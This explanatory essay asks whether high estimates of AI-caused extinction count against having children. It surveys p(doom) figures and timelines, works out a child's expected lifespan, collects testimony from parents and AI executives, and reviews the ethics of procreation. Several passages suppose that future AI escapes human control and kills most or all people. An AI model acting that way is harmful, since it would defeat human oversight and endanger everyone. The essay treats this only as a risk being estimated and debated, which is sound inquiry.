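# Do high estimates of extinction risk from AI count against having children?

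## What do estimates of extinction from AI say about a child born now?

Some researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it may cause human extinction within decades, or even years. People who share that belief have asked whether they should still have children. This is partly a forecasting question, about how likely extinction is and how soon it might come, and partly an ethical one, about what having a child would mean for the child, the parents and everyone else.

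For a long time, only a small group of people worried about extinction from AI. The worry reached the general public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Most of those estimates do not measure how likely a child born now is to die young, which is what a prospective parent would want to know.

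### What the numbers measure

People usually express this risk as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A parent can learn very little from a p(doom) figure unless the person giving it states both the outcome and the period it covers.

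*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in the strict sense that no living members of the species remain. The paper points out that people live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to varying degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay from November 2026, cites a RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. So a child's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe could be higher than the chance of extinction.

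A child's chance of dying because of AI could also be lower than p(doom), because p(doom) can include outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but survives. Some studies also count much smaller disasters as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, included any event that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In a world of eight billion people, an event that killed a million would on average give a child about a one in eight thousand chance of dying.

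Most extinction scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will match or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. People in the field call a timeline short if the forecast date is within about ten years.

### Estimates in late 2026

The estimate that most alarmed the public came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic. Replying to Coxon, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Unusually, his estimate specifies both an outcome and a period, but GDN Online noted that he called the risk from existing models low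 and did not explain how future ones would kill everyone.

Other insiders have given higher estimates, but on terms that make them hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which recruited through its own contacts and admits that the sample is not representative.

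Surveys of the wider field give lower figures. The best known, by the research group AI Impacts, is now mostly of historical interest. In late 2023 its staff polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three wordings:

| What AI Impacts asked about | Median | Mean |
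|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing the same | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about extinction from losing control of AI drew a higher median than the question about extinction from AI advances in general, even though extinction from one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from all of them together. Different people answered each version, which may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to treat any of these figures as a measurement.

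AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. About one in ten of the invited researchers responded, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The question still combined extinction with disempowerment and had no time limit.

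Forecasters outside the field tend to give lower estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, as of March 2026, at a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about three percentage points. At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) attributes this gap partly to how familiar experts are with the basic ideas of AI safety. A worried parent who asks a chatbot will probably get an answer near 10%, which was the median across 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That paper warns that the models are likely repeating published polls.

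### A timeline is not a chance of dying

Much of the alarm in November 2026 was about how soon advanced AI would arrive. The research group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Within days, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. By then, under its definition, a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human ones. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

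These forecasts change a lot. At the start of 2026, the same group expected superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Not everyone who takes the danger seriously accepts the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The evidence is also weaker than the headlines suggest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, and that OpenAI found only a small speed-up when it used a similar measure on its own models.

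Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the view of AI progress behind the short dates. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. They also doubt that the feedback loop has started in earnest. They argue that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but that when AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the papers they produced.

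Even if the AI Futures Project is right, its forecast supplies only the first of three probabilities that must be multiplied to estimate a child's risk of death: the chance that such AI arrives in a given period, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the chance that the catastrophe kills the child. The middle of the group's range is a 50% chance of arrival before 2028. With that figure, a parent who thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone gets a 5% risk, while one who puts that chance at 60% gets a 30% risk. These parents should feel very differently about having a child, even though they accept the same timeline.

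### Why nobody can check the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the problem in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). An insurer can price a driver's risk because there are records of many similar drivers, but there are no such records for machines that outthink their makers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid strike, though nobody has ever seen one, because they can use physics and data from thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent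 record on ordinary questions) gave 0.38%.

Track records may not settle whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. This argument is strongest for low estimates, such as 1% when the true probability might be one in a million. We could detect much sooner that a forecaster habitually gives 10% to things that almost never happen. But we would detect it from forecasts of events like elections and wars, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to an event unlike any before it.

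Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' own paper cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were asked from the doomers' perspective, and he doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers share the concern.

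An unverifiable estimate can still be an honest statement of what a well-informed person expects. A product manager at Metaculus made a similar argument in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, saying that stated probabilities at least make it possible to hold forecasters to account. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the numbers in public policy, and allow that they may help private decision-makers. Parents are private decision-makers, but they should not treat a 10% estimate of extinction risk like a 10% risk that a doctor reads off a table.

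### From a risk to a child's years

To work out what the estimates would mean for a child born now if they were right, we assume for simplicity that the child would live to exactly 80 unless AI caused human extinction first. We ignore illness, accidents and any other way AI could end the child's life.

Start with a 10% risk that falls evenly over the next ten years and then disappears, which is roughly Hubinger's lower bound plus an optimistic assumption about what follows. Nine times in ten the child lives to 80. Otherwise the child dies during the decade, at five on average:

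0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5 years

A 50% risk that falls evenly over twenty years and then disappears gives:

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 years

In both cases the danger passes. If it persists instead, we can describe it with a hazard, which is the rate at which extinction occurs per year, given that it has not happened yet. If 90% of possible futures survive each decade, the hazard *h* is −ln(0.9)/10, or about 1.05% a year. If half survive every twenty years, it is ln(2)/20, or about 3.5% a year. With a constant hazard, the chance of being alive at age *t* is e^(−*ht*), and expected life is the area under that curve from birth to 80, which is (1 − e^(−80*h*))/*h*.

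At the lower hazard, the chance of surviving all eight decades is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so expected life is (1 − 0.43)/0.0105, about 54 years. At the higher hazard, the chance of surviving all four twenty-year periods is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so expected life is (1 − 0.0625)/0.0347, about 27 years.

| Risk of extinction | Expected life | Reaches 18 | Reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years, then none | 72.5 years | 90% | 90% |
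| The same hazard for life | 54 years | 83% | 43% |
| 50% over twenty years, then none | 45 years | 55% | 50% |
| The same hazard for life | 27 years | 54% | 6% |

So "10% in a decade" could reduce a child's expected life by 7.5 years or by 26, depending on the risk after that decade, which the estimate doesn't cover. In the 50% case, the child's chance of growing up is almost the same whether or not the risk continues, but expected adulthood is shorter if it does. Timing also matters when the total risk is fixed. If a 50% risk is spread evenly over the whole 80 years, expected life is 60 years, not 45. A 50% estimate with no period, like Irving's, is consistent with either figure, and even with a full 80 years if the catastrophe comes after the child has died of old age.

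The warnings mostly tie the danger to an event. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die. That suggests the risk is concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, which makes the figures in which the danger passes more plausible. Those figures could still be wrong, because surviving the first superintelligence does not guarantee surviving the next.

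If the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction is spread evenly between now and 2100, it reduces a child's life expectancy by about two months. The AI experts' 3% reduces it by about a year and a quarter, and the most pessimistic estimate in the table reduces it by 53 years.

These figures are all averages across very different outcomes. With a 10% risk that later passes, an average lifespan of 72.5 years means that a child has a 90% chance of a full life and a 10% chance of dying at about age five.

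### Whose reasons?

Someone who says "I'm not having children because of AI" may mean several things, and the table is directly relevant to only one of them, the child's interests. Even for that, counting years is not enough, because it doesn't measure how good they are. It also matters whether the child would have a life worth living, one that contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. Forecasts cannot settle whether a short life of that kind wrongs the child or is a gift, because that is a moral question.

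The parents' own interests include the joy of raising a child, the money they spend and sleep they lose doing it, and not having to watch a child die. Some of the joy comes early, but plans for grandchildren depend on the chance that the child survives for decades.

A few of the people asking this question are trying to reduce the risk, and might forgo children to spend more time on it. That reason could hold even if their own child were certain to reach 80. It depends on how much one person's extra hours would reduce the risk, which p(doom) does not measure.

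Finally, a birth affects other people, both those who will share a world with the child and those who hope there will be a next generation. Reasons concerning the child, the parents and other people can conflict. A couple might think that their child would be glad to have lived, even briefly, and still decide that they could not bear to lose the child.

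## Who has let the risk decide, and which way?

People who took the high estimates seriously were deciding whether to have children years before Coxon resigned. Some decided not to have a child, or not to have another. Others chose to have children, including some of the most pessimistic. Nearly everything known about them comes from their own posts and interviews.

### The early debate

The question first came up among people who had read about AI risk for years, on an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the early 2020s, someone nearing the age to start a family asked there whether it was already too late. This person had always wanted children. For a while they had coped with the forecasts by planning as if humanity would survive, since their choices would matter most if it did, and they had meant to have children in case it did. Then the forecast dates drew closer,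 and even thinking about children became distressing.

One parent replied that they had given up on a second child because their estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 had risen from 30% to above 70%. This is about as clear a case as the record contains of a forecast changing someone's decision, because the parent already had a child and stopped when the estimate rose. But both percentages are about when advanced AI will arrive, and the parent gave no p(doom).

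Another reply came from someone who had spent about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its bleak view of humanity's chances of survival, and who claimed to be among the most pessimistic forecasters. This person was having a child that year and wanted others to know it, as proof that someone so pessimistic could still have children. But the reply also said that someone who thinks disaster is quite likely within two years has a decent reason not to spend that time pregnant or looking after an infant.

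So a very high p(doom) did not settle the decision by itself. One sceptical participant doubted that it ever does. They said they had watched this discussion dozens of times, and people always did what they had wanted to do anyway and found reasons afterwards. That is too cynical about the parent who stopped at one child, but it fits some of the other cases quite well.

By June 2023 the idea had reached the press. Das (2023), in *‘Hold off from having kids because of AI’*, reported that Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, had said in a podcast interview that people without children should hold off because of AI. He was advising them to wait, not to rule out children. Waiting helps only if the risk becomes clearer while the person can still have a child, and a 38-year-old has much less time for that than a 25-year-old.

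Around the start of 2024, another member of the same forum asked whether it was a good idea to have a baby that year. A post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, had prompted the question. He had wondered whether the last person who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work had already been born. That worry is about jobs, and it could come true even if a child born that year lived to 80. People who say AI has put them off having children are not always worried about extinction.

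Most of those who answered favoured having children. One woman, whose second child was due in January, had assumed before having her first that a child would not be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after that child was born, she felt strongly that it would have been worth it. A parent of four said that AI risk would not have changed their decision. One of the few who disagreed expected superintelligence within five years and thought that nobody should create a life under present conditions. But this person was already an antinatalist, someone who thinks it generally wrong to create new people, and had argued as early as 2012 for holding off on having children.

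Later in 2024 a mother with school-age children wrote about raising them while expecting AI to transform the world, for better or worse. Her children already existed, so the risk could change only how she raised them. She had kept them in ordinary school, partly because the pandemic had convinced her they would not be happier out of it. But she was trying to live as though life might be short, with more hugs and more travel, even when that meant missing school. She and her husband had asked the older children, who said they were glad to be alive even if humans did not last much longer.

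In the replies to her essay, one new parent with a three-month-old daughter planned to stop at one child. The parent had not expected how hard it would be to want so badly to give the girl a good world and feel unable to. Another person wanted children with a girlfriend but generally avoided mentioning AI around her because a podcast about it had made her very anxious. Couples usually decide together whether to have children, but in this couple the girlfriend had less information than her partner.

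### A blogger who expects no family

In 2025 a blogger who had hoped to raise a family wrote that advanced AI would prevent it. He thought AI would more likely than not kill every human within 20 years. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance of superintelligence within the participants' lifetimes at about 85% and his p(doom) at about two thirds. He gave no period for his p(doom), but he put the chance of doom in the next two years at under 20%.

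Extinction was only part of his reason. He had wanted to raise children in a world much like the present one, and he expected that world to vanish even if everybody survived. He thought AI might then be able to simulate the family life he had missed, but he did not want that. He thought it would be wrong to put simulated children who could feel in a world worse than the one outside, and he had no wish to raise children who could not feel. He therefore expected to have no children, whether or not humanity survived.

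A commenter who works in AI objected, telling him that he could have a family and had chosen not to. She put his chance of raising one in a fairly normal way at over 90%. He answered that by having a family he meant raising a child from birth to 18, which he could not do if everyone died first.

It took them several exchanges to find out how far apart they were. Pressed for numbers, the commenter offered two very rough ones: a 1% chance that anyone builds superintelligence within 20 years, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone within a century of being built. Multiplied together, they give

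0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Even that overstates the risk she sees in a child's first 20 years, because most of the century covered by the second estimate would come later. The blogger's figure for 20 years was above one half, at least a thousand times higher. Another participant pointed out that a family in the United States probably faces a bigger risk from ordinary causes than the one she was describing.

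The commenter said she had not realised at first how high his estimate was. Her main point had been that someone whose p(doom) is high but below 50% can still expect to raise a family. Even at his estimate, she thought there was some chance of it, and that he could try if he really wanted to. They disagreed partly about values, since she thought people had always had children without any assurance that the world would stay the same, but mostly about the forecast. Someone with her estimate has more reason to worry about cars than about AI, so AI hardly affects their decision.

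### What the people building AI say and do

The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) took the question to the heads of the leading AI companies. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, began work on it in 2023, around the time he and his wife learned they were having a baby. The couple became the centre of the story, according to *'I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?'* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Roher puts the question in that title to Tristan Harris, whose talk on the dangers of AI inspired the film, and Harris, visibly affected, replies that the news is not good. Roher wanted to know how frightened to be, rather than whether to become a father, because the baby was already on the way.

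Roher and his co-director Charlie Tyrell also asked AI executives whether it was still safe to have children. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was the most enthusiastic. "I think it's a great time to have a kid," she said, as quoted in Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*, adding that she would probably have another. Sam Altman of OpenAI called parenthood exciting and overwhelming, and said he stayed up every night reading books on raising a child. He was not worried about children growing up with AI, though he said they would never be smarter than AI in raw IQ, according to Yoonseo Lee of the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought having children was a wonderful idea.

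Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, was less reassuring. Lee reports that he said there was too much uncertainty and people should do whatever they were going to do anyway, and that he knew this was not a satisfying answer. He was telling people to leave AI out of the decision because nobody knows enough about it, without assuring them that their children would be safe.

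All four have an obvious interest in sounding reassuring. An AI executive who advised against having children would be telling customers, staff and regulators that the company's product might kill them. Ostrovsky found that the chief executives spent most of their time on screen reciting talking points. Roher expected this from Altman and did not think a filmmaker would trip him up. Ted Tremper, a producer, says the film deliberately leaves their answers unsatisfying to show that even the people at the top have no plan.

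Anthropic has also used a very different tone with investors. In a leaked draft of the prospectus for its public share sale, the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to press reports cited in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Companies use a prospectus to list whatever might go wrong, including things they consider unlikely, so the warning does not prove that Daniela Amodei was hiding a high estimate. But anyone who relies on her answer has heard only the optimistic part of the company's position.

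What executives do is better evidence than what they say on camera. Altman recently became a father, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* that he cannot imagine working out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT, a remark that also promotes his company's product. Having a child is a much larger commitment than giving an interview, so Altman evidently does not regard the risk as a decisive reason against having one, though his estimate of it could still be high. The forum member from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same choice while expecting the worst.

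By contrast, the journalist Karen Hao has said that many in the AI industry have decided against children because they doubt that the world will "be around much longer". Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, made this widely quoted remark in an August 2025 interview, The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025). She was answering the interviewer, who had wondered why tech bosses were not more concerned about what they were doing, given that they must care about their children's future. She named nobody, gave no number and did not say how she knew.

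Hao may not have meant bosses. The headline attributes the choice to them, and the question was about them, but she moved straight on to "more extreme parts of the community", where some people look forward to a superior intelligence replacing humanity. Someone who holds that view might have no children for reasons other than fear. Hao has interviewed people at OpenAI since 2019 and may well know some who fit her description. A few researchers and forum members have said publicly that AI risk kept them from having a child, or a second one. None of them runs a major AI company, and Altman and Daniela Amodei, who each help run one, both have children. Hao's remark is believable if it means that some people in AI have made this choice, but no public evidence supports it as a claim about many executives.

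### Parents in September 2026

Until Coxon's resignation in the autumn of 2026, most of the people asking the question already knew the arguments. *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, in Tom's Guide, describes a text from the writer's mother asking why a researcher would say such a thing. Within weeks of the resignation, CNN was reporting on frightened parents.

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) opens with Molly Kinder, who read the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school. Kinder had researched AI's effects on work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and left to found an organisation on the same subject. But she reacted as a mother, according to Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the story. She cleared her morning and wrote a long series of posts about her fear. She said it was the first time that something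 outside her control had truly frightened her.

Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, thought hard about whether to have a child, and climate change was among her worries. Her late mother had written, while making the same decision, that life is worth repeating, and this helped persuade Black to have one. Extinction from AI was not on her mind when her son was born, about three and a half years before the report, but she now describes it as a constant low noise in the background. She tries not to let it take over and says she has to believe in a future for her family.

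Another parent, a therapist from North Carolina, travelled to Washington with Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, and was in tears by the end of every meeting. On online forums, some parents wrote that they felt guilty about bringing a child into this world. Julie Scelfo, a mother of three who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, was more concerned about what technology is already doing to children's education and mental health.

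These mothers described fear, and some described guilt, but none was deciding whether to have a first child, and Vesti.bg does not report that any had dropped plans for another. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, was the only person in the story who had let AI risk affect that choice. He has no children, partly because he worries about what will happen if people lose control of AI. He had worried about this for more than 15 years, and in 2023 he initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many prominent researchers signed. He said that if he had a child, he would be outraged at the people gambling with that child's life.

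Krueger attributed his decision only partly to AI risk. He did not say what his other reasons were, or whether he would have had children without the risk. Many people who cite AI probably also have several reasons for the same choice and cannot reliably tell which one made the difference.

Newly frightened parents could also find experts who thought the alarm was a mistake. The Los Angeles Times reported that Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, told people to think of extinction forecasts as prophecies because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. A prospective parent who read both Hubinger and Vermeer that month would have struggled to choose between them, and might reasonably have put off deciding whether to have children, more out of confusion than because of any particular p(doom).

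### What nobody has counted

There is no good estimate of how many people have forgone children because they expect AI to end humanity. The testimony shows that some have, and that some very pessimistic people have had children anyway. It cannot show the proportions, because everyone in it volunteered.

Relying on people who volunteer their stories could bias the evidence in either direction. A forum about AI risk attracts people with unusually high estimates, so it probably has a higher share of people who have changed their plans than the general public. But a question about whether to have a baby attracts parents, who tend to be glad they had theirs and would find it hard to say otherwise where their children might one day read it. People who quietly decided against a child may see no reason to post about it. A person who never wanted children may find AI an easier explanation to give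 than the real one, especially among friends who also worry about AI.

The polls that appeared during the alarm were not about having children. Vesti.bg cites a finding that 64% of Americans think it somewhat or very likely that AI will become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. The question, as reported, gives no date and includes threats that humanity survives. In a separate CNN poll, majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters said that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

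General surveys on why people have fewer children than they would like are not much help unless they offer AI as an answer. Without that option, a person who fears extinction might choose something like "the state of the world", as might someone worried about war. Even an "AI" option would combine fear of extinction with fear that a child will never find work, the worry in Yudkowsky's post.

A useful poll would survey people who are still deciding whether to have children, with separate questions about extinction and jobs. It would also need to include a question about whether they wanted children before they heard about the risk. Otherwise, people like the antinatalist on the forum would be counted as having decided against children because of AI. Interviewing the same people again a year or two later would be better still, because plans for children often change for other reasons.

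We cannot quickly find the answer in birth records. A couple who stopped trying for a baby in the week of Coxon's resignation would not affect the number of births until about June 2027. Even then, a small fall would be very hard to attribute to AI, because birth rates in many countries were already falling.

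## Is a life that may end early unfair to the child?

Parents who feel guilty about bringing a child into this world, as some did in September 2026, usually think they have wronged someone, and the obvious victim is the child. The argument behind the guilt goes something like this:

1. A child born now may die young because of AI.
2. The parents know this when they decide to have the child.
3. It is wrong to create someone while knowing that they may die young.

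If all three are true, the parents act wrongly. Anyone who accepts the high estimates has to accept the first two. But the third can't be right as it stands, because any child may die of cancer at ten or in a car crash at twenty, and hardly anyone thinks that all parents therefore act wrongly. It would have to apply only to a large chance of an early death, and even then it would need a reason why creating such a life is wrong.

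### A happy child who dies at ten

The simplest reason not to have a child would be that a short life is bad for the child. Julia Wise, a mother who has tried to live as though life might be short, finds this worry about fairness unintuitive in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child given the risk of nuclear war, and he said yes. She thinks it is better for someone to have a reasonably happy life cut short than never to be born. Most children seem to her to be having a pretty good time from about the age of one, so she thinks even 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for them.

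Her evidence about children's happiness is thin. She acknowledges that there isn't good data, perhaps because it is hard to know how meaningful children's answers are. She relies partly on the idea that happiness follows a U-shaped curve over life, which one of her readers pointed out is questionable. But her argument only requires that a healthy, loved child usually enjoys life, and most parents would agree with that.

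A girl might have friends, learn to swim, fight with her brother, and die at ten when AI kills everyone. If she dies instantly and never knew it was coming, her life is worth living, because it contains ten mostly good years and almost nothing bad beyond what an ordinary childhood contains. One person on the forum where AI researchers had debated the question wrote that they would still prefer to have been created even if their parents had known in advance that their child would die at ten.

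The answer might be different if the girl spent years terrified because her parents talked about little besides the risk, or if she died slowly. Some forum members guess that AI would kill people quickly, but nobody knows. Wise also assumes that death is the worst that could happen, and admits that she hasn't thought through the alternatives.

An antinatalist in the same discussion imagined a child being told that her parents never expected her to learn to drive or have a first kiss, and was sure the child would feel that someone had played a cruel joke on her. She might well be angry, but people can be furious that their lives will be short without wishing they had never been born.

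Wise's claim that living is "better" for the child needs a correction. If existing were better for the girl, then never existing would have been worse for her. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan objects, in the section *Possible People* of *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), that nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. He prefers to say that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than the alternative. Wise can accept this and keep her main point.

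### No duty to create her

Most people don't think the girl's parents have a moral reason to create her just because her life would be good for her. They accept the procreation asymmetry, which Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967 and McMahan named in 1981. As Frick (2014) states it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, if a future person would foreseeably have a life that is not worth living, that in itself is a strong moral reason not to create them, but there is no moral reason to create a person just because their life would be worth living.

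So a couple who decide against having the girl do her no wrong, even if she would have lived happily to 80. They don't need to cite AI to justify their decision. But although they have no moral reason to create her, that doesn't give them a reason not to.

One argument against having children is that every life contains some bad things, which count against creating it. If the good things count for nothing, the balance is always against having a child, and a death at ten makes it worse. Johann Frick answers with an analogy. A tennis professional who plays an amateur gains no glory by winning but would be humiliated by losing. The professional will certainly lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse the match as long as they win enough points to win overall, because the points they win cancel the ones they lose. If they have some other reason to play, such as raising money for charity,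 they can play. In the same way, the good things in a life can cancel the bad things without obliging anyone to create it. The parents' other reason is usually that they want a child.

When we help people who already exist, the good things we give them both make up for bad ones and give us a reason to act. McMahan, in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009), thought it looked ad hoc to say that when we create someone, good things make up for bad ones but give us no reason to act. Frick replies that our reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing, much as our reasons to keep a promise depend on having made one. You should keep your promises, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this more plausible than earlier defences but still criticise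 it.

Other philosophers have tried to explain the asymmetry differently. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit it. On his account, the suffering in a future life gives us a reason that requires us not to create it, while the happiness gives us only a reason that permits us to create it. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores the view that a bad life is worse than never existing, but a good life is not better than, worse than or equal to never existing. McMahan himself concludes that we have a moral reason to give someone a good life by creating them. These views differ on how much the girl's happiness counts in favour of having her, but none of them makes it wrong to create a happy child.

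Real parents are also choosing a gamble, since they don't know whether their child will die at ten or live to 80. Writing about genetic disease, Frick distinguishes children who might have escaped a terrible condition from those who could not have existed without it, because any embryo without it would have become a different person. Parents cannot tell a child in the second group that the gamble was likely to turn out well for *them*, because that child never had a chance of a good life. They can say it to a child in the first group, and Frick thinks this justifies taking the risk if the chance of a miserable life is low enough.

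Frick was not writing about AI, but the risk of extinction is like a condition that the child might escape, because it doesn't depend on which sperm met which egg. Parents who put the risk at 10% could honestly tell their daughter that she herself had a 90% chance of surviving. Their choice is also easier to defend than that of the parents in Frick's example, because she would get some happy years even if extinction cut her life short.

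### Two arguments against creating anyone

The philosopher David Benatar thinks that parents always lose this gamble. He argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm, because of a difference between pain and pleasure:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

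Never existing is clearly better with respect to pain. Benatar thinks existing has no real advantage with respect to pleasure, because a person who never exists isn't there to miss it. He concludes that never existing is better even than a life that would have been blissful apart from a single pinprick.

Benatar's argument implies that it is wrong to have the girl, but AI has almost nothing to do with it, because the argument would count just as much against having a child who was certain to live to 80. One antinatalist who replied to Wise wrote that giving birth is unfair to children whether the world ends in a year, in ten years or never. Benatar does think that death is a serious harm, so he could say that dying early makes being born even worse for the child. But a person who would happily have had children in a world without AI cannot use his argument to explain why they have changed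 their mind.

The argument is also weak at the top right of the table, which counts the absence of pain as good even if nobody exists to benefit from it. If McMahan is right that nothing can be worse for someone who never exists, it is hard to see how anything can be better for them either. Benatar could reply that we should be glad, for the sake of the person who would have suffered, that they were never born. But he would then need to explain why we shouldn't also be sorry for the sake of the person who would have been happy. His main defence is that his table explains the procreation asymmetry. This defence is not very strong, because Frick, Pummer and Nebel all offer explanations of the asymmetry that do not make every birth a harm.

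Seana Shiffrin makes a more modest argument, which Frick also discusses. She thinks we may sometimes hurt people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious driver's arm to pull them from a car about to explode. But it is much harder to justify hurting someone just to give them a bonus. In her example, a rich man cannot visit or contact the people on a neighbouring island, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man admits he is better off overall, but the rich man still seems to have done something wrong.

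Shiffrin thinks having a child resembles dropping the gold. Every life contains serious harms that the child cannot agree to. These harms don't save the child from anything worse, since never existing would not have harmed the child. She concludes that having children is always morally problematic, though not always wrong. A high p(doom) fits easily into her argument because it adds a large chance of early death to the harms the child never agreed to.

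Frick has two replies. One is that the islanders could have consented, and only the political tensions between the islands kept the rich man from asking them, whereas nobody could ever be asked whether they want to be created. I don't think this reply works by itself, because it would still seem wrong to break an unconscious stranger's arm in order to leave $5 million in their pocket. A better explanation is that the stranger already has a life that was going perfectly well without the money, while a child who has not been conceived has no life to interfere with.

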